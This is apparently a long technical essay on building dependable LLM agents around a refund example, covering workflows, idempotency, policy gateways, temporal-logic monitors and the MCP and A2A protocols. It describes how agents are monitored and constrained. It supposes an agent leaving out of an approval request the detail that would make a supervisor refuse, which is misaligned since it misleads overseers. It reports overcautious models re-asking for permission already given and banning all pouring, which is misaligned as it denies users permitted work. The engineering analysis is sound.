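Temporal, a system for building programs that can recover from crashes, separates the repeatable parts of a program from the rest, such as model calls and payments. Pydantic, which makes tools for Python, explains in its documentation that the repeatable parts must execute identically when they run again with the same inputs. After a crash, Temporal reruns the repeatable code and supplies the saved results of the calls that had finished. Anthropic's workflow scripts also block access to the clock and to random numbers, so that a relaunched script makes the same calls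 as before.

Like the session log in Anthropic's Managed Agents, saved state doesn't prevent a second payment if the program crashes after the money has gone out but before recording it. The payment system has to recognise the repeated request by an identifier called an idempotency key. MetaCTO's *Durable Execution for AI Agents* recommends deriving the key from the run's identifier and the step number. But a customer who sends the same complaint twice starts two runs with different keys, and so could be refunded twice. A key made from the order and the item would be the same in both runs.

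Keys also expire, typically after 24 hours for payment services, according to the software engineering blog tianpan.co (2026). Waiting for the supervisor does no harm because the key is first sent in PAY, but a weekend outage could outlast the key. The blog's *Agent Idempotency* therefore advises checking with the target system whether the operation has already happened before retrying.

A key relies on a repeated request being the same as the original, but a model that generates the request again after a crash might change the amount. The fixed-order state machine avoids this by repeating the payment from its saved record, so the item and the amount stay the same.

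Where a system stores its results also affects which steps it repeats after a failure. When one agent in an Anthropic workflow script fails, relaunching the script reruns that agent and every agent that started after it, including those that had finished. If one of these agents had already issued a refund, only a check in the payment system would stop it from issuing another.

### Costs, faults and approvals

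*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), a paper on assigning customs codes to goods, cites the usual reasons for fixing the stages of a task: lower variance, easier debugging and tighter control of cost. The shop can work out its maximum cost from the table of states. An ordinary refund takes two model calls, and with three attempts at each, the total can't exceed six. The number of calls in a model-directed agent depends on when the model ends the task, unless the harness sets a limit.

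In *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, Lwin and Kumar (2026) had three models translate programs from COBOL, an old business language, into Python. They kept the models, instructions and tools the same and changed only whether ordinary code or the model controlled the order of steps. On complex groups of programs, the code-controlled version used about 400,000 to 700,000 tokens for each successful translation, while the model-controlled version often needed 1.75 to 2.25 million. In the group where costs differed most, each successful translation cost about $40 with the code-controlled version and over $140 with the model-controlled one.

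The results on quality were mixed. The fixed order gave slightly higher average accuracy, and at the 5th percentile, a measure of the worst runs, its lead was between 0.3 and 1 percentage point. But the model-directed version more often produced a program that passed all its tests:

| Model | Fixed order | Model-directed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.2% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 91.0% | 93.7% |
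| Grok Code Fast 1 | 87.2% | 90.6% |

The share of cases that are entirely right may matter more to a shop than average accuracy, so this experiment supports the argument about cost much better than any claim that fixed steps give better results. Lwin and Kumar also note that their task has clear stages and automatic tests, which may have favoured the fixed order.

Faults are easier to locate when each state leaves a typed result. Suppose a customer receives $240 for one broken lamp. If the claim record lists both lamps, the error is in READ. If it lists one, the error is in the code that adds up the refund. The shop can also test each state separately. It can run READ on a thousand old complaints and compare the records with those its staff would have written, without moving any money. Ordinary tests can check DECIDE at $199, $200 and $201.

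Approvals happen at a known place, too. A refund above $200 must pass through APPROVE before it reaches PAY, and code sends the supervisor the same fields every time. Software engineer Sean Goedecke doubts that this makes workflows safer, arguing in *Build agents, not pipelines* that developers can put the same restriction inside an agent's tools, for example by letting an email tool send to only one address. Prompt injection is possible in either design.

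He is right that the refund tool can enforce the $200 limit whether code or the model chooses the steps. The fixed order also controls what the supervisor sees. A model-directed agent writes its own request for approval and may leave out the detail that would have led the supervisor to refuse.

### Cases that fit none of the states

The main objection is that developers can write states only for cases they foresaw. The claim record has a deadline field because someone thought of deadlines, but it has no field for a customer who wants the replacement lamp sent to a sister's address and the difference in postage refunded. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, an undated white paper that recommends sequential workflows for compliance checks, concedes that these workflows give up flexibility in such cases to gain predictability.

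Goedecke adds that a workflow must collect the relevant information before it calls the model, and finding out what is relevant can be as hard as solving the problem. If a customer writes "the same thing happened as last time", READ has only the message and the current order, whereas an agent could search for the earlier complaint. For this reason, Goedecke considers it impossible to build a working coding agent as a fixed pipeline. He also thinks the 2024 distinction is at least partly obsolete because agents have improved so much since then.

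The usual reply is to send such cases elsewhere, and the state machine above sends them to a person. *Workflow vs. Agent* describes another arrangement, in which a script handles simple refunds and an agent handles the rest. The shop could limit that agent to ten steps and give it tools for searching orders and writing to the customer, but not for paying. The agent would have to finish by returning the same claim record as READ, which DECIDE would then process. An employee would still have to handle requests that can't be expressed in such a record.

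This works only if the system detects that a case is unusual. For example, a customer might write that her lamp arrived cracked and gave her child an electric shock. READ could return a valid record of one damaged item. The shop would then refund $120 and send a friendly message, and nobody would learn that it was selling a dangerous lamp. A parallel call that checks only whether the message contains anything the record leaves out would catch some of these cases, but it would add a model call for every complaint.

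Exceptions can also become routine. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) proposes letting an agent handle a new kind of task first, then extracting a fixed workflow from its traces once the method has been shown to work. It puts token use at 10,000 to 50,000 for work that agents lead, 1,000 to 5,000 for fixed steps with some model calls, and zero for plain code. If the agent kept handling changes of address in the same way, the shop could add a state for them. However, traces show only what worked in past cases, and new states can remain after they are no longer needed, as Anthropic found with other assumptions built into a harness.

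Goedecke knew of several projects that had moved from pipelines to agents and none that had done the reverse. Larson has repeatedly replaced agents with pipelines for recurring tasks once he knew the steps. Both still favour starting with an agent. Goedecke recommends this when developers are in doubt, because an agent is easier to build and gives them something to compare a later workflow with. Larson prototypes with an agent until he understands the workflow and what makes it difficult. Rewriting the agent as a workflow has also become quick. Larson gives a coding agent the prompt and the logs of some recent runs, and usually has a working replacement within minutes.

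## The case for formal rules enforced outside the model

A shop can let the model choose the order of steps and still rule out some outcomes. On this view, separate code should check every action with consequences, such as paying a refund, before it happens. Developers then need to know which actions could do harm and what must be true before each one, but they don't have to foresee messages like the one about the cracked lamp.

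### A gateway between the model and its tools

In *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems*, Alenezi (2026) requires every action with side effects to pass through a policy gateway, so the model never calls the tools for these actions directly. The gateway is ordinary code that receives each call the model requests. If a call breaks a rule, the agent has to revise its plan before anything runs. Each tool therefore needs a typed contract, which lists the fields a call must contain, what the tool returns and the conditions for using it.

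The refund tool could reject a payment above $200 by itself. A gateway handles every tool call in a run, so it can also enforce rules that connect several actions, such as requiring the agent to look up an order before writing to the customer about it.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and what to do if they hold. In their example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, and a rule asks for confirmation unless Bob is a verified family member. A refund rule would look like this:

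```
rule @inspect_refund
trigger
    issue_refund
check
    amount_over(200)
    !approval_recorded
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

Instead of asking a person, a rule can stop the run, take a prescribed action or make the model re-examine its plan. A developer still has to write the functions that check the conditions. For example, `approval_recorded` has to search the run's earlier events.

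### What must be established before an action

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that the usual tests reward agents for carrying on when they lack something they need. One benchmark, AgentBench, compares the final state of a database with the correct one. An agent that guesses a missing record number and gets lucky scores as well as one that checked. They propose "informed abstention", a pause that blocks the next tool call, names what is missing and leads to a way of getting it. Applied to refunds, it covers these cases:

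| What is missing | Example | What the agent does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The refund request has no item number | Asks the customer which lamp broke |
| Confirmed state | The payment service hasn't reported whether an earlier refund went through | Makes a limited check, then hands over to an employee |
| Authority | The refund is $240 and no approval is on record | States the order and the amount, and asks the supervisor |

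Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models on 144 simulated tasks in personnel administration and server management. In 120 of them something was missing, and the agent should have paused. In the other 24 the user had supplied everything, including permission. The models worked with no policy, with the policy in their instructions, or with code that checked each call. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of the 120 tasks in which the agent paused, and the second is the share of the 24 it completed:

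| Model | No policy | Policy in the instructions | Checks in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 45.8% | 81.7% / 62.5% | 90.8% / 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 91.7% | 63.3% / 83.3% | 87.5% / 75.0% |

With the policy in its instructions, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 permitted tasks, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. With checks in code, it completed 22. Llama completed 22 with no policy but only 18 with checks, so the checks can also prevent legitimate work. Each task accounts for about four percentage points, so small differences mean little.

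The authority check in this experiment depended partly on a second model, which read the conversation and judged whether the user had authorised that particular action. A shop can avoid relying on a model's judgement by having the supervisor approve refunds with a button, which leaves a record that code can look up.

### One rule, event by event

The $200 rule is about order, since the approval has to come before the payment. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a notation for statements about sequences of events, and engineers have long used it to verify software and hardware. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, apply it to language-model agents. For a given order, the rule needs two statements, each true or false at every step:

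- `big`: the agent requests a refund above $200
- `ok`: the supervisor approves the refund

The rule is then

φ = ¬big W ok

The sign ¬ means "not", and W means "weak until". The formula forbids any big refund until the approval occurs, even if the approval never comes. Ordinary "until" would require an approval in every run, including one that pays $120 and doesn't need it.

To check the rule during a run, the monitor rewrites the formula after each event into whatever the rest of the run must satisfy. Alamdari and colleagues use this technique, called progression. For φ it gives

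new formula = ok ∨ (¬big ∧ φ)

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and the monitor fills in the current values of `ok` and `big`. Suppose both lamps arrived cracked and the agent waits for the supervisor:

| Event | big | ok | Calculation | Formula afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent looks up the order | false | false | false ∨ (true ∧ φ) | φ |
| Agent asks the supervisor | false | false | false ∨ (true ∧ φ) | φ |
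| Supervisor approves | false | true | true ∨ (true ∧ φ) | true |
| Agent requests $240 | true | false | none needed | true |

After the approval the formula is true, and no later event can change that. In another run, the agent doesn't wait for the reply:

| Event | big | ok | Calculation | Formula afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent looks up the order | false | false | false ∨ (true ∧ φ) | φ |
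| Agent asks the supervisor | false | false | false ∨ (true ∧ φ) | φ |
| Agent requests $240 | true | false | false ∨ (false ∧ φ) | false |

A monitor that reads the trace afterwards can only report this violation. A gateway does the same calculation on the requested call before the tool runs. If the result is false, it blocks the call, keeps the previous formula and returns the reason, so the agent can still wait for the supervisor and try again.

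Elkoussy and Perez (2026) built a gateway of this kind in *AgentLTL* and point out that it can't enforce every rule. For example, a rule might require that every refund eventually be followed by a message to the customer. No single call breaks this rule, because the message could always come later, so the software can check whether the rule was followed only after the run ends.

The formula φ also leaves out the amount. If the supervisor approved $240 and the model swapped two digits and requested $420, the request would pass the check. AgentLTL allows variables, so a developer could require, for every amount x above $200, that no refund of x occurs until the supervisor has approved x.

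### Code or a language model as the judge

A shop could have a language model, rather than a formula, decide from the trace whether the agent obeyed the rule. Alamdari and colleagues compared the two methods on logs of agents that delivered packages, cooked meals and did science experiments in simulated environments. In their monitor, TRAC, a language model labels what happened at each step and code updates the formula. The language models acting as judges received the rules in English, and some also received examples of compliance and violation.

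TRAC found the violations more accurately than the judges, and small models that only labelled events did better than the largest models judging whole logs. Giving the judges correct labels for every step did not reliably help, so they had more difficulty with the order of events than with recognising them. In a separate test, models had to say whether one event ever followed another, with the two separated by 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about ten steps, and their accuracy eventually fell close to chance. Frontier models handled this rule, but they also got worse with distance when the rule combined many such sequences. None of the models could use tools in that test, and a model that wrote and ran a short script would be working much as TRAC does.

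TRAC depends on correct labels. Alamdari and colleagues proved that when TRAC reports a violation, nothing that happens later can make the run comply, but the proof assumes that the labeller never makes mistakes. The language models they measured were right 98 to 99% of the time in the science environment and 77 to 79% in package delivery, where the larger models did little better than the smallest. If errors are independent, a run with 20 labels has about a one in three chance of containing a wrong one at 98% accuracy.

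The $200 rule mostly avoids this problem, because code can read the amount from the typed call and the approval from a database. A rule against promising a refund before looking up the order still has the problem, because a promise can take any wording, so a person or a model has to recognise it.

### Where the rules come from

The shop took the $200 rule from its own policy. For other risks, developers first have to work out what could go wrong. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method used in fields such as aviation to find hazards in how parts of a system interact. Developers list everyone the agent affects and what each values. They turn each value into a possible loss, look for behaviour that would cause it, and write a rule against that behaviour.

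Their example is an agent that resolves clashes in a calendar. It can list events, change them and send emails. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, and the email gives away the appointment. Each tool worked correctly, and the harm came from using them together. The first two rows below follow Doshi and colleagues, and the last applies the method to refunds:

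| Who | Loss | Behaviour that causes it | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar user | Private details leak | The agent puts event details in an email | No email may contain data that is private to its recipient |
| Other attendees | They hear of a change too late | The agent moves an event and tells nobody | After each change, the agent emails every attendee |
| Refund customer | The promised money never arrives | The agent announces a refund and ends the run | A run that has announced a refund can't end before the payment |

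In the scheme Doshi and colleagues propose, a rule enforced by code can block an action, require it, allow it without asking the user, or make the user confirm it first. They want to reserve confirmations for cases where a loss is possible, because people who are asked too often stop paying attention.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea by describing the calendar agent in Alloy, a tool that searches every possible run up to a fixed length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found runs that leaked private data. It found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people. This result applies to the Alloy model of the agent, in which every piece of data already has the right privacy label. They had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a working agent.

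Rules can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues mention the cautious option of banning all emails once the agent has read the calendar. If the agent must also notify attendees when it moves a meeting, it would have no permitted next step after reading the calendar and moving one. Developers need to check for such dead ends as well as for leaks.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that performs hazard analyses. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged model call and a report that goes out while validation errors remain. Each of the 29 resulting principles maps to a specific place in the code that enforces it.

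### Goal models that delegate to a language model

Requirements can also shape the program itself. *Toward a Requirements-Driven Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Developing Trustworthy AI Agent Systems* (Banihashemi, Lespérance and Liaskos, 2026) starts with a goal model, a diagram of who wants what. The diagram breaks each goal into subgoals, which are either all necessary or alternatives to one another. To organise a meeting, for example, an agent must collect the participants' constraints, either by email or by an online poll, and then find a time. The designers decide which parts a language model should handle. Here it reads the emails and lists the times that suit each participant, and a conventional solver picks the time.

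They then translate the diagram into IndiGolog, a programming language based on logic. Its ancestor is Golog, one of the languages that Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling (2003) survey in *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents*. A Golog program can leave choices open, and the interpreter looks for a sequence of actions in which every action is possible when its turn comes. In simplified notation, a refund program might be:

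```
proc(refund_settled(O),
     [delegate(model, claim_read(O)),
      ndet(replacement_sent(O), refund_paid(O))]).

poss(pay(O, A), or(A =< 200, approved(O, A))).
```

The program first has the language model read the claim. The word `ndet` marks an open choice between a replacement and a refund. The last line is a precondition, so the interpreter can't choose a course that pays $240 without approval. Before release, developers can also have the interpreter search for runs that break a rule. Banihashemi and colleagues suggest checking that their system never picks a time before it has heard from all the important participants.

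This design gives the language model much less freedom than a gateway does, because people write the strategies and the model receives only subgoals. In that respect it is closer to a workflow. Banihashemi and colleagues worked out one example and reported no tests. Like the state machine, this design still accepts a well-formed but false reading of a message.

### Programs that come with proofs

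In the strictest version, an agent must write both a program and a proof that it is correct. In F*, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, a developer states what a program must do, and the checker accepts the program only if the proof holds for every input. Unlike the linters in OpenAI's experiment, which enforced a structure on the code, a proof covers what the code computes.

According to F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, agents have been able to write such programs and proofs on a large scale since late 2025. In a few weeks they formalised a standard algorithms textbook. They also wrote a garbage collector for the programming language OCaml, the part of its runtime that frees unused memory. The collector's proofs run to more than 100,000 lines, and it can replace the original in OCaml 4.14.0. Another project of similar size produced a verified version of TLS 1.3,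 the protocol that secures web connections, and this version works with the widely used OpenSSL software. Nobody has to trust the agent that wrote a proof, because the checker examines every step.

Someone has to read the statement that the agent proved. The shop might ask for a function that calculates refunds, with a proof that the refund never exceeds the total price of the damaged items. A function that always returns zero meets that condition, so the shop would have to require that the refund equal the total. The F* project also warns that people must check whether what the agents proved is what they meant. The proof also assumes that the list of damaged items is correct, since no theorem can establish that a lamp arrived cracked.

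### What the checks cost

The checks take very little time. Wang and colleagues measured about 1.4 milliseconds to read in a rule and another one to three milliseconds to evaluate its conditions, while the agents' runs took roughly 10 to 25 seconds. Waiting for a supervisor takes far longer.

A bigger drawback is that rules can keep an agent from completing safe tasks. In a simulated household, AgentSpec's rules stopped a robot agent from carrying out any of the hazardous tasks in ten categories, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Wang and colleagues had written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the benchmark, so the result shows that code can enforce such rules, but not that developers would think of the right ones for a real home.

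Having a model write the rules saves effort but introduces errors. Rules written by OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, caught 87.26% of the risky programs in one test and prevented five of eight traffic violations in another. Given the guideline not to pour liquids in ways that lead to unsafe results, o1 wrote a rule banning all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. Newer models probably write better rules, but they would also have to guess which kinds of pouring are unsafe, because the guideline doesn't specify them.

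Elkoussy and Perez found that the response to a violation strongly affects how well agents comply. Their seven models had to follow set procedures with simple arithmetic tools. When the gateway blocked a bad call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it, five models followed the procedures better. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved most, from 0.596 to 0.867 on a scale where 1 means full compliance. The other two got slightly worse. When repeated violations ended the run, three of the seven complied less than with no enforcement, since they had no chance to recover. A limit on payments can't allow repeated calls through in this way, because the agent could exceed the limit by asking twice.

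Higher compliance also did not always mean more correct answers. Without enforcement, Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.874 for compliance but answered 43% of the tasks correctly, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.735 and answered 94% correctly. Enforcing a procedure is more useful when the procedure matters in itself, as the supervisor's approval does.

Some monitors are designed to intervene earlier. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes one that estimates the probability that a run will stay safe and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold. It too adds only milliseconds of delay. Alamdari and colleagues tested a version of TRAC that looks three steps ahead, and at least one type of intervention reduced violations for every model in every environment. Intervening earlier means acting on a forecast, which may be wrong.

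People also have to write and maintain the rules. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian expect that a small team can do this for a limited set of tools. With hundreds of tools, they think it becomes a governance problem, because it requires people with expert knowledge and the authority to set policy. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers and found that requirements work made up the smallest share of the contributions. This is a serious gap, because formal enforcement depends heavily on getting the requirements right. The review also found limited evidence from sustained operation.

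A gateway applies a wrong rule as reliably as a right one. If a developer types 2,000 instead of 200, refunds of up to $2,000 will go out without approval, and every check will pass. Some aims can't be written as rules. The shop may want its agent to treat customers fairly, but no event in the trace marks a reply as fair. A model could label each reply, but the check would then depend on a model's judgement again.

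Blocking an action can do harm when a task is half finished. Elkoussy and Perez warn that ending a run in the middle of a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. If the gateway stopped the refund agent after it cancelled the family's replacement lamp but before it paid the $120, the family would have neither the lamp nor the money. The rule's author would need to specify who takes over at that point or how to undo the cancellation.

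## The case for specifying how agents deal with one another

A gateway checks only the calls that pass through it. If the shop's refund agent hands work to another company's agent, the shop can't put a gateway around that agent, read its instructions or find out which model it uses. Some developers therefore specify what happens between agents: the role each one plays, the messages it may send and what it must then do for the others. Each company decides how its own agent works internally.

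Suppose the shop sends card refunds through a payment company, which has its own agent. The family's $120 has to arrive before they leave on Friday. The shop can see the messages the two agents exchange and, later, its bank records.

### Announcement, bid, award and report

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) described how computers on a network could share work without a central controller. For each task, one computer, the manager, hands out the work and collects the results, and another, the contractor, does the work. Any computer can take either role, and often has both at once for different tasks.

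Smith's example is a network that maps vehicle traffic. Some of its computers have processing power but no sensors, so they look for others that do:

1. **Announcement.** Computer 25 broadcasts the task. The message states who may bid (computers with a sensor in area A), what a bid must contain and when bidding closes.
2. **Bid.** Each eligible computer compares the announcements it has received and bids to the nearest manager. Computer 42 sends its position and a list of its three sensors.
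3. **Award.** Computer 25 chooses bidders that cover its area well, and tells computer 42 which two sensors to use.
4. **Report.** Computer 42 sends back results, either in stages or all at once. If it passes on part of the task, it becomes the manager for that part.

The manager wants good coverage and the contractor wants a short distance, and neither has to know how the other decides.

Bids are binding, so a computer that bids on several tasks may win them all, and it then works through them in order. Smith considered letting winners refuse, but that would have added at least one extra message per contract. He had tried these choices only in simulation and called them tentative. If a manager has already chosen a computer, it can skip the bidding and send a "directed contract", which the recipient accepts or refuses with a reason. The shop has only one payment company, so it needs a directed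 contract.

In 2002 the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents made the Contract Net an industry standard. FIPA (2002) added explicit rejections and kept the rule that once the manager accepts a proposal, the agent that made it "acquires a commitment to perform the task". That agent must later report success or failure. The standard doesn't cover some awkward cases, including what happens when an action is cancelled or a conversation ends unexpectedly.

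### What a message commits its sender to

FIPA also defined a language for messages. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (Lillis, 2012) traces it to speech-act theory, the philosophical idea that people do things by speaking, such as promising or naming a ship. As with Shoham's agents, each message has a type as well as content. For example, "the door is closed" and "please close the door" can have the same content but different types, inform and request.

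The difficulty was defining what the types mean. In FIPA's language, an agent may send an "inform" message only if it believes the content. An earlier language, KQML, had a similar rule for "tell", and also required the sender to know that the receiver wanted the information. No recipient can check such conditions. If the payment company's agent reports that it has paid the refund, the shop can look for the payment, but it can't check what the agent believed. Lillis notes that many implementations ignored the official meanings. In those implementations, a message's only effect on the receiving agent was to add a belief that the message had arrived.

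Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, started from what agents owe one another. He wrote a commitment as

C(x, y, G, p)

where x is the debtor, y is the creditor, p is the condition the debtor has to bring about, and G is the group whose rules apply and which settles disputes. Anyone who sees a promise can record the commitment without knowing what the debtor believes or intends. Whether p has come about is a question about the world, unless p itself mentions someone's state of mind.

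A later notation, used in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, leaves out the group and adds a condition that triggers the debt. The payment agent's commitment would be

C(payment agent, shop, shop orders the refund, $120 paid by Thursday 18:00)

Code can follow this commitment from one event to the next:

| Event | State of the commitment |
|---|---|
| The payment agent accepts the terms | Conditional |
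| The shop orders the refund | Detached, meaning the payment agent now owes it |
| The payment goes through on Wednesday | Satisfied |
| Or: the payment agent backs out after the order | Violated |
| Or: the shop releases the payment agent | Terminated |

Singh allowed debtors to cancel their commitments, because agents sometimes can't do what they promised, but he considered the rules for cancelling as important as the conditions for success. He also let a debtor hand its role to another agent. If the payment company handed its role to a bank, the bank would owe the shop the refund. In Smith's scheme, by contrast, a contractor that passes on work still answers to its own manager.

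Singh also points out that a debtor can create a commitment by stating it, but can't always discharge one that way. The messages show that the payment agent owes $120, but confirming that it has paid requires a payment record.

### Agent to tool: the Model Context Protocol

Two protocols now cover much of this ground. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. Its main software libraries are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of the July 2026 version. In shortened form, a call to a refund tool looks like this:

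```
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: issue_refund

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "issue_refund",
            "arguments": {"order": "5512", "amount": 120}}}
```

Earlier versions opened a session before the first call. Now every request carries the client's identity and abilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. A client can use an optional call, `server/discover`, to find out what a server offers, and can keep a copy of the tool list for as long as the server allows. If a tool needs to keep state between calls, it returns an identifier that the model passes back in the next call.

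A gateway can route or block a call by reading only the two headers that begin with `Mcp-`. The shop's gateway can use them to stop an agent from using the refund tool at all. To apply the $200 rule, it still has to read the whole request, because the amount is in the body.

A tool can also pause to request input by returning the result type `input_required`. The client then repeats the original call with the answer attached. A refund tool could request the supervisor's approval this way, but it should look up the approval in the shop's records instead of relying on what the client attached.

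Authorisation takes up most of the time developers spend connecting systems, according to the announcement. Under the new rules, a client must check which authorisation server it is using before it completes a login, and it can't reuse one server's credentials with another. These rules help establish who is calling, but the shop still has to decide whether that caller may refund $120 on order 5512.

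### Agent to agent: A2A

In April 2025, Google published Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for delegation from one agent to another. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". Version 1.0 dates from March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the protocol's four basic objects: the agent card, the task, the message and the artifact, which is the task's output.

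An agent publishes its card at a fixed path on its website. The card gives the agent's name, skills, addresses and login method, and lists the formats it accepts in order of preference. The client uses the first one it supports. A message can contain text, files, links or structured data. The recipient may answer directly or open a task, which then moves between these states:

| State | In the refund task |
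|---|---|
| SUBMITTED, WORKING | The payment agent has the request or is acting on it |
| INPUT_REQUIRED | It needs something from the shop, such as the order number |
| AUTH_REQUIRED | It needs the shop to authenticate |
| COMPLETED | It reports that it has finished |
| FAILED, CANCELED, REJECTED | The task has ended without a refund, or the agent has declined it |

A ninth state, UNSPECIFIED, is only a placeholder. The Agentic AI Foundation, which took over the protocol in August 2026, lists REJECTED and AUTH_REQUIRED among the additions since the 2025 guides. Sending another message to a task that has ended produces an error.

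By default, the client waits until the task ends or needs something. For longer jobs it can check back regularly, keep a connection open for updates or have the other agent notify it. Ghumare warns that the same notification may arrive twice, so the shop's software mustn't treat a second COMPLETED notice as a second refund.

### What the new protocols leave out

| Older idea | In A2A |
|---|---|
| Open announcement and competing bids | Absent: a client reads agent cards and chooses |
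| Directed contract that the recipient can refuse | Present: the agent can answer REJECTED |
| Interim and final reports | Present: status updates and artifacts |
| Message types such as "inform" and "promise" | Absent: one operation carries any text or data |
| Binding commitment | Absent |

The last row matters most to the shop. The WORKING state describes what an agent is doing now, but no state records a promise to finish. The agent can move the task to FAILED on Friday morning without breaking any rule of the protocol. COMPLETED is also only the agent's own report, and Singh would not have accepted it as proof of payment.

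Without the message types, agents can use natural language instead. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) write in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that this makes agents far more flexible, but warn that it brings back misunderstandings that formal languages were meant to prevent. Order 5512 contains two lamps, so if the shop's agent asks for a refund on "the lamp", the other agent can't tell which one to refund. A fixed vocabulary didn't guarantee understanding either, since KQML split into incompatible dialects.

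Agent cards have a related weakness. Beheshti, Chang and eight colleagues study service-oriented computing, or how to build software from separately run services. In their 2026 manifesto, *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing*, they object that agents advertise their abilities in "unverified, non-binding natural language descriptions", whereas older web services published formal interface descriptions. They call MCP and A2A "scaffolds, not foundations".

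The complaint is fair, although parts of a card do bind the agent. If an agent's card lists notifications as unsupported, the agent must answer any request for them with a specific error. But other agents read the skills section to decide where to send work, and Ghumare finds its sample requests "closer to product copy than to documentation". Version 1.0 also supports signed cards, according to *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*. A valid signature shows who signed the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the agent can do the work the card describes.

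### A delegation contract for the refund

Beheshti and colleagues propose adding a delegation contract, which states what an agent may do on someone's behalf, within what limits and for how long, whether they can withdraw the permission, and who is accountable. In one of their examples, a purchasing agent stays within its technical permissions but does more than the organisation meant to delegate. The shop's contract with the payment agent might read:

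```
task:         refund item 2 (cracked lamp) of order 5512
authority:    exactly $120, only to the card that paid for the order
deadline:     Thursday 18:00
evidence:     payment reference, amount and time
withdrawal:   by the shop, until the payment is sent
passing on:   allowed, but the payment company still owes the refund
```

The shop's own code fills in the amount and the deadline. For a refund above $200, it sends nothing until the supervisor approves. The shop's agent then sends the contract as structured data in an A2A message, and the payment agent has to return a signed acceptance before the shop treats the payment agent as committed. A2A's states don't include this acceptance step, so the two companies have to agree on it themselves.

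When the task reaches COMPLETED, the shop's code looks up the payment reference in its account records and compares the amount, the order and the time. If they match, it marks the commitment as satisfied. If no payment has arrived by Thursday at 18:00, it marks the commitment as violated and alerts an employee, who must check that no payment is still on its way before sending the money by another route.

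The payment company also needs to enforce the $120 limit, because the shop would discover a wrong payment only afterwards. The payment company's ordinary software could read the authority line and refuse any other amount, or the shop could supply a credential that works only for one payment of $120.

The contract doesn't cover everything. For example, the payment records can't be used to tell whether the other agent copied the customer's details somewhere it shouldn't have. Which company bears the loss if the refund goes wrong is a legal question. The manifesto contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how often such contracts would prevent a failure.

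### What happens when agents work in teams

Two studies of agent teams offer indirect evidence. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined runs of seven multi-agent systems. Expert annotators read about 150 traces and identified 14 kinds of failure. They agreed closely when they labelled traces independently, with a kappa score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model then applied the labels to a collection of more than 1,600 traces.

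Roughly two-fifths of the failures came from how developers specified or designed the system, for example when agents didn't follow their roles or didn't detect when to stop. About a third came from interactions between agents, and the rest, a little over a fifth, came from missing or faulty checks on the result. In one case, an agent that managed phone data had the information that the username had to be a phone number. It didn't pass this on to the supervising agent, which kept trying to log in with the wrong username and never requested an explanation for the failed logins.

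A typed interface that described the username would probably have prevented that failure. Cemri and colleagues are less hopeful about standard message formats in general, because these breakdowns occurred between agents that already shared a framework. A format can carry the missing fact, but an agent still has to recognise that the other agent needs it.

They also tried repairs on ChatDev, a system in which agents play the staff of a software company. Its success rate on a small set of programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4% with clearer role descriptions. It reached 40.6% with a different structure, in which work continued until a senior agent confirmed that every review was satisfied. These results support specifying roles and conditions for completion. However, ChatDev still failed most of the tasks, and the systems ran on models that are now old.

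The second study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, December 2025), tested whether dividing the work among agents helps at all. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents working independently, agents under a coordinator, agents discussing as equals, and a mixture of the last two. It covered 180 combinations of team, model and task, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and kept the tools and token budgets the same.

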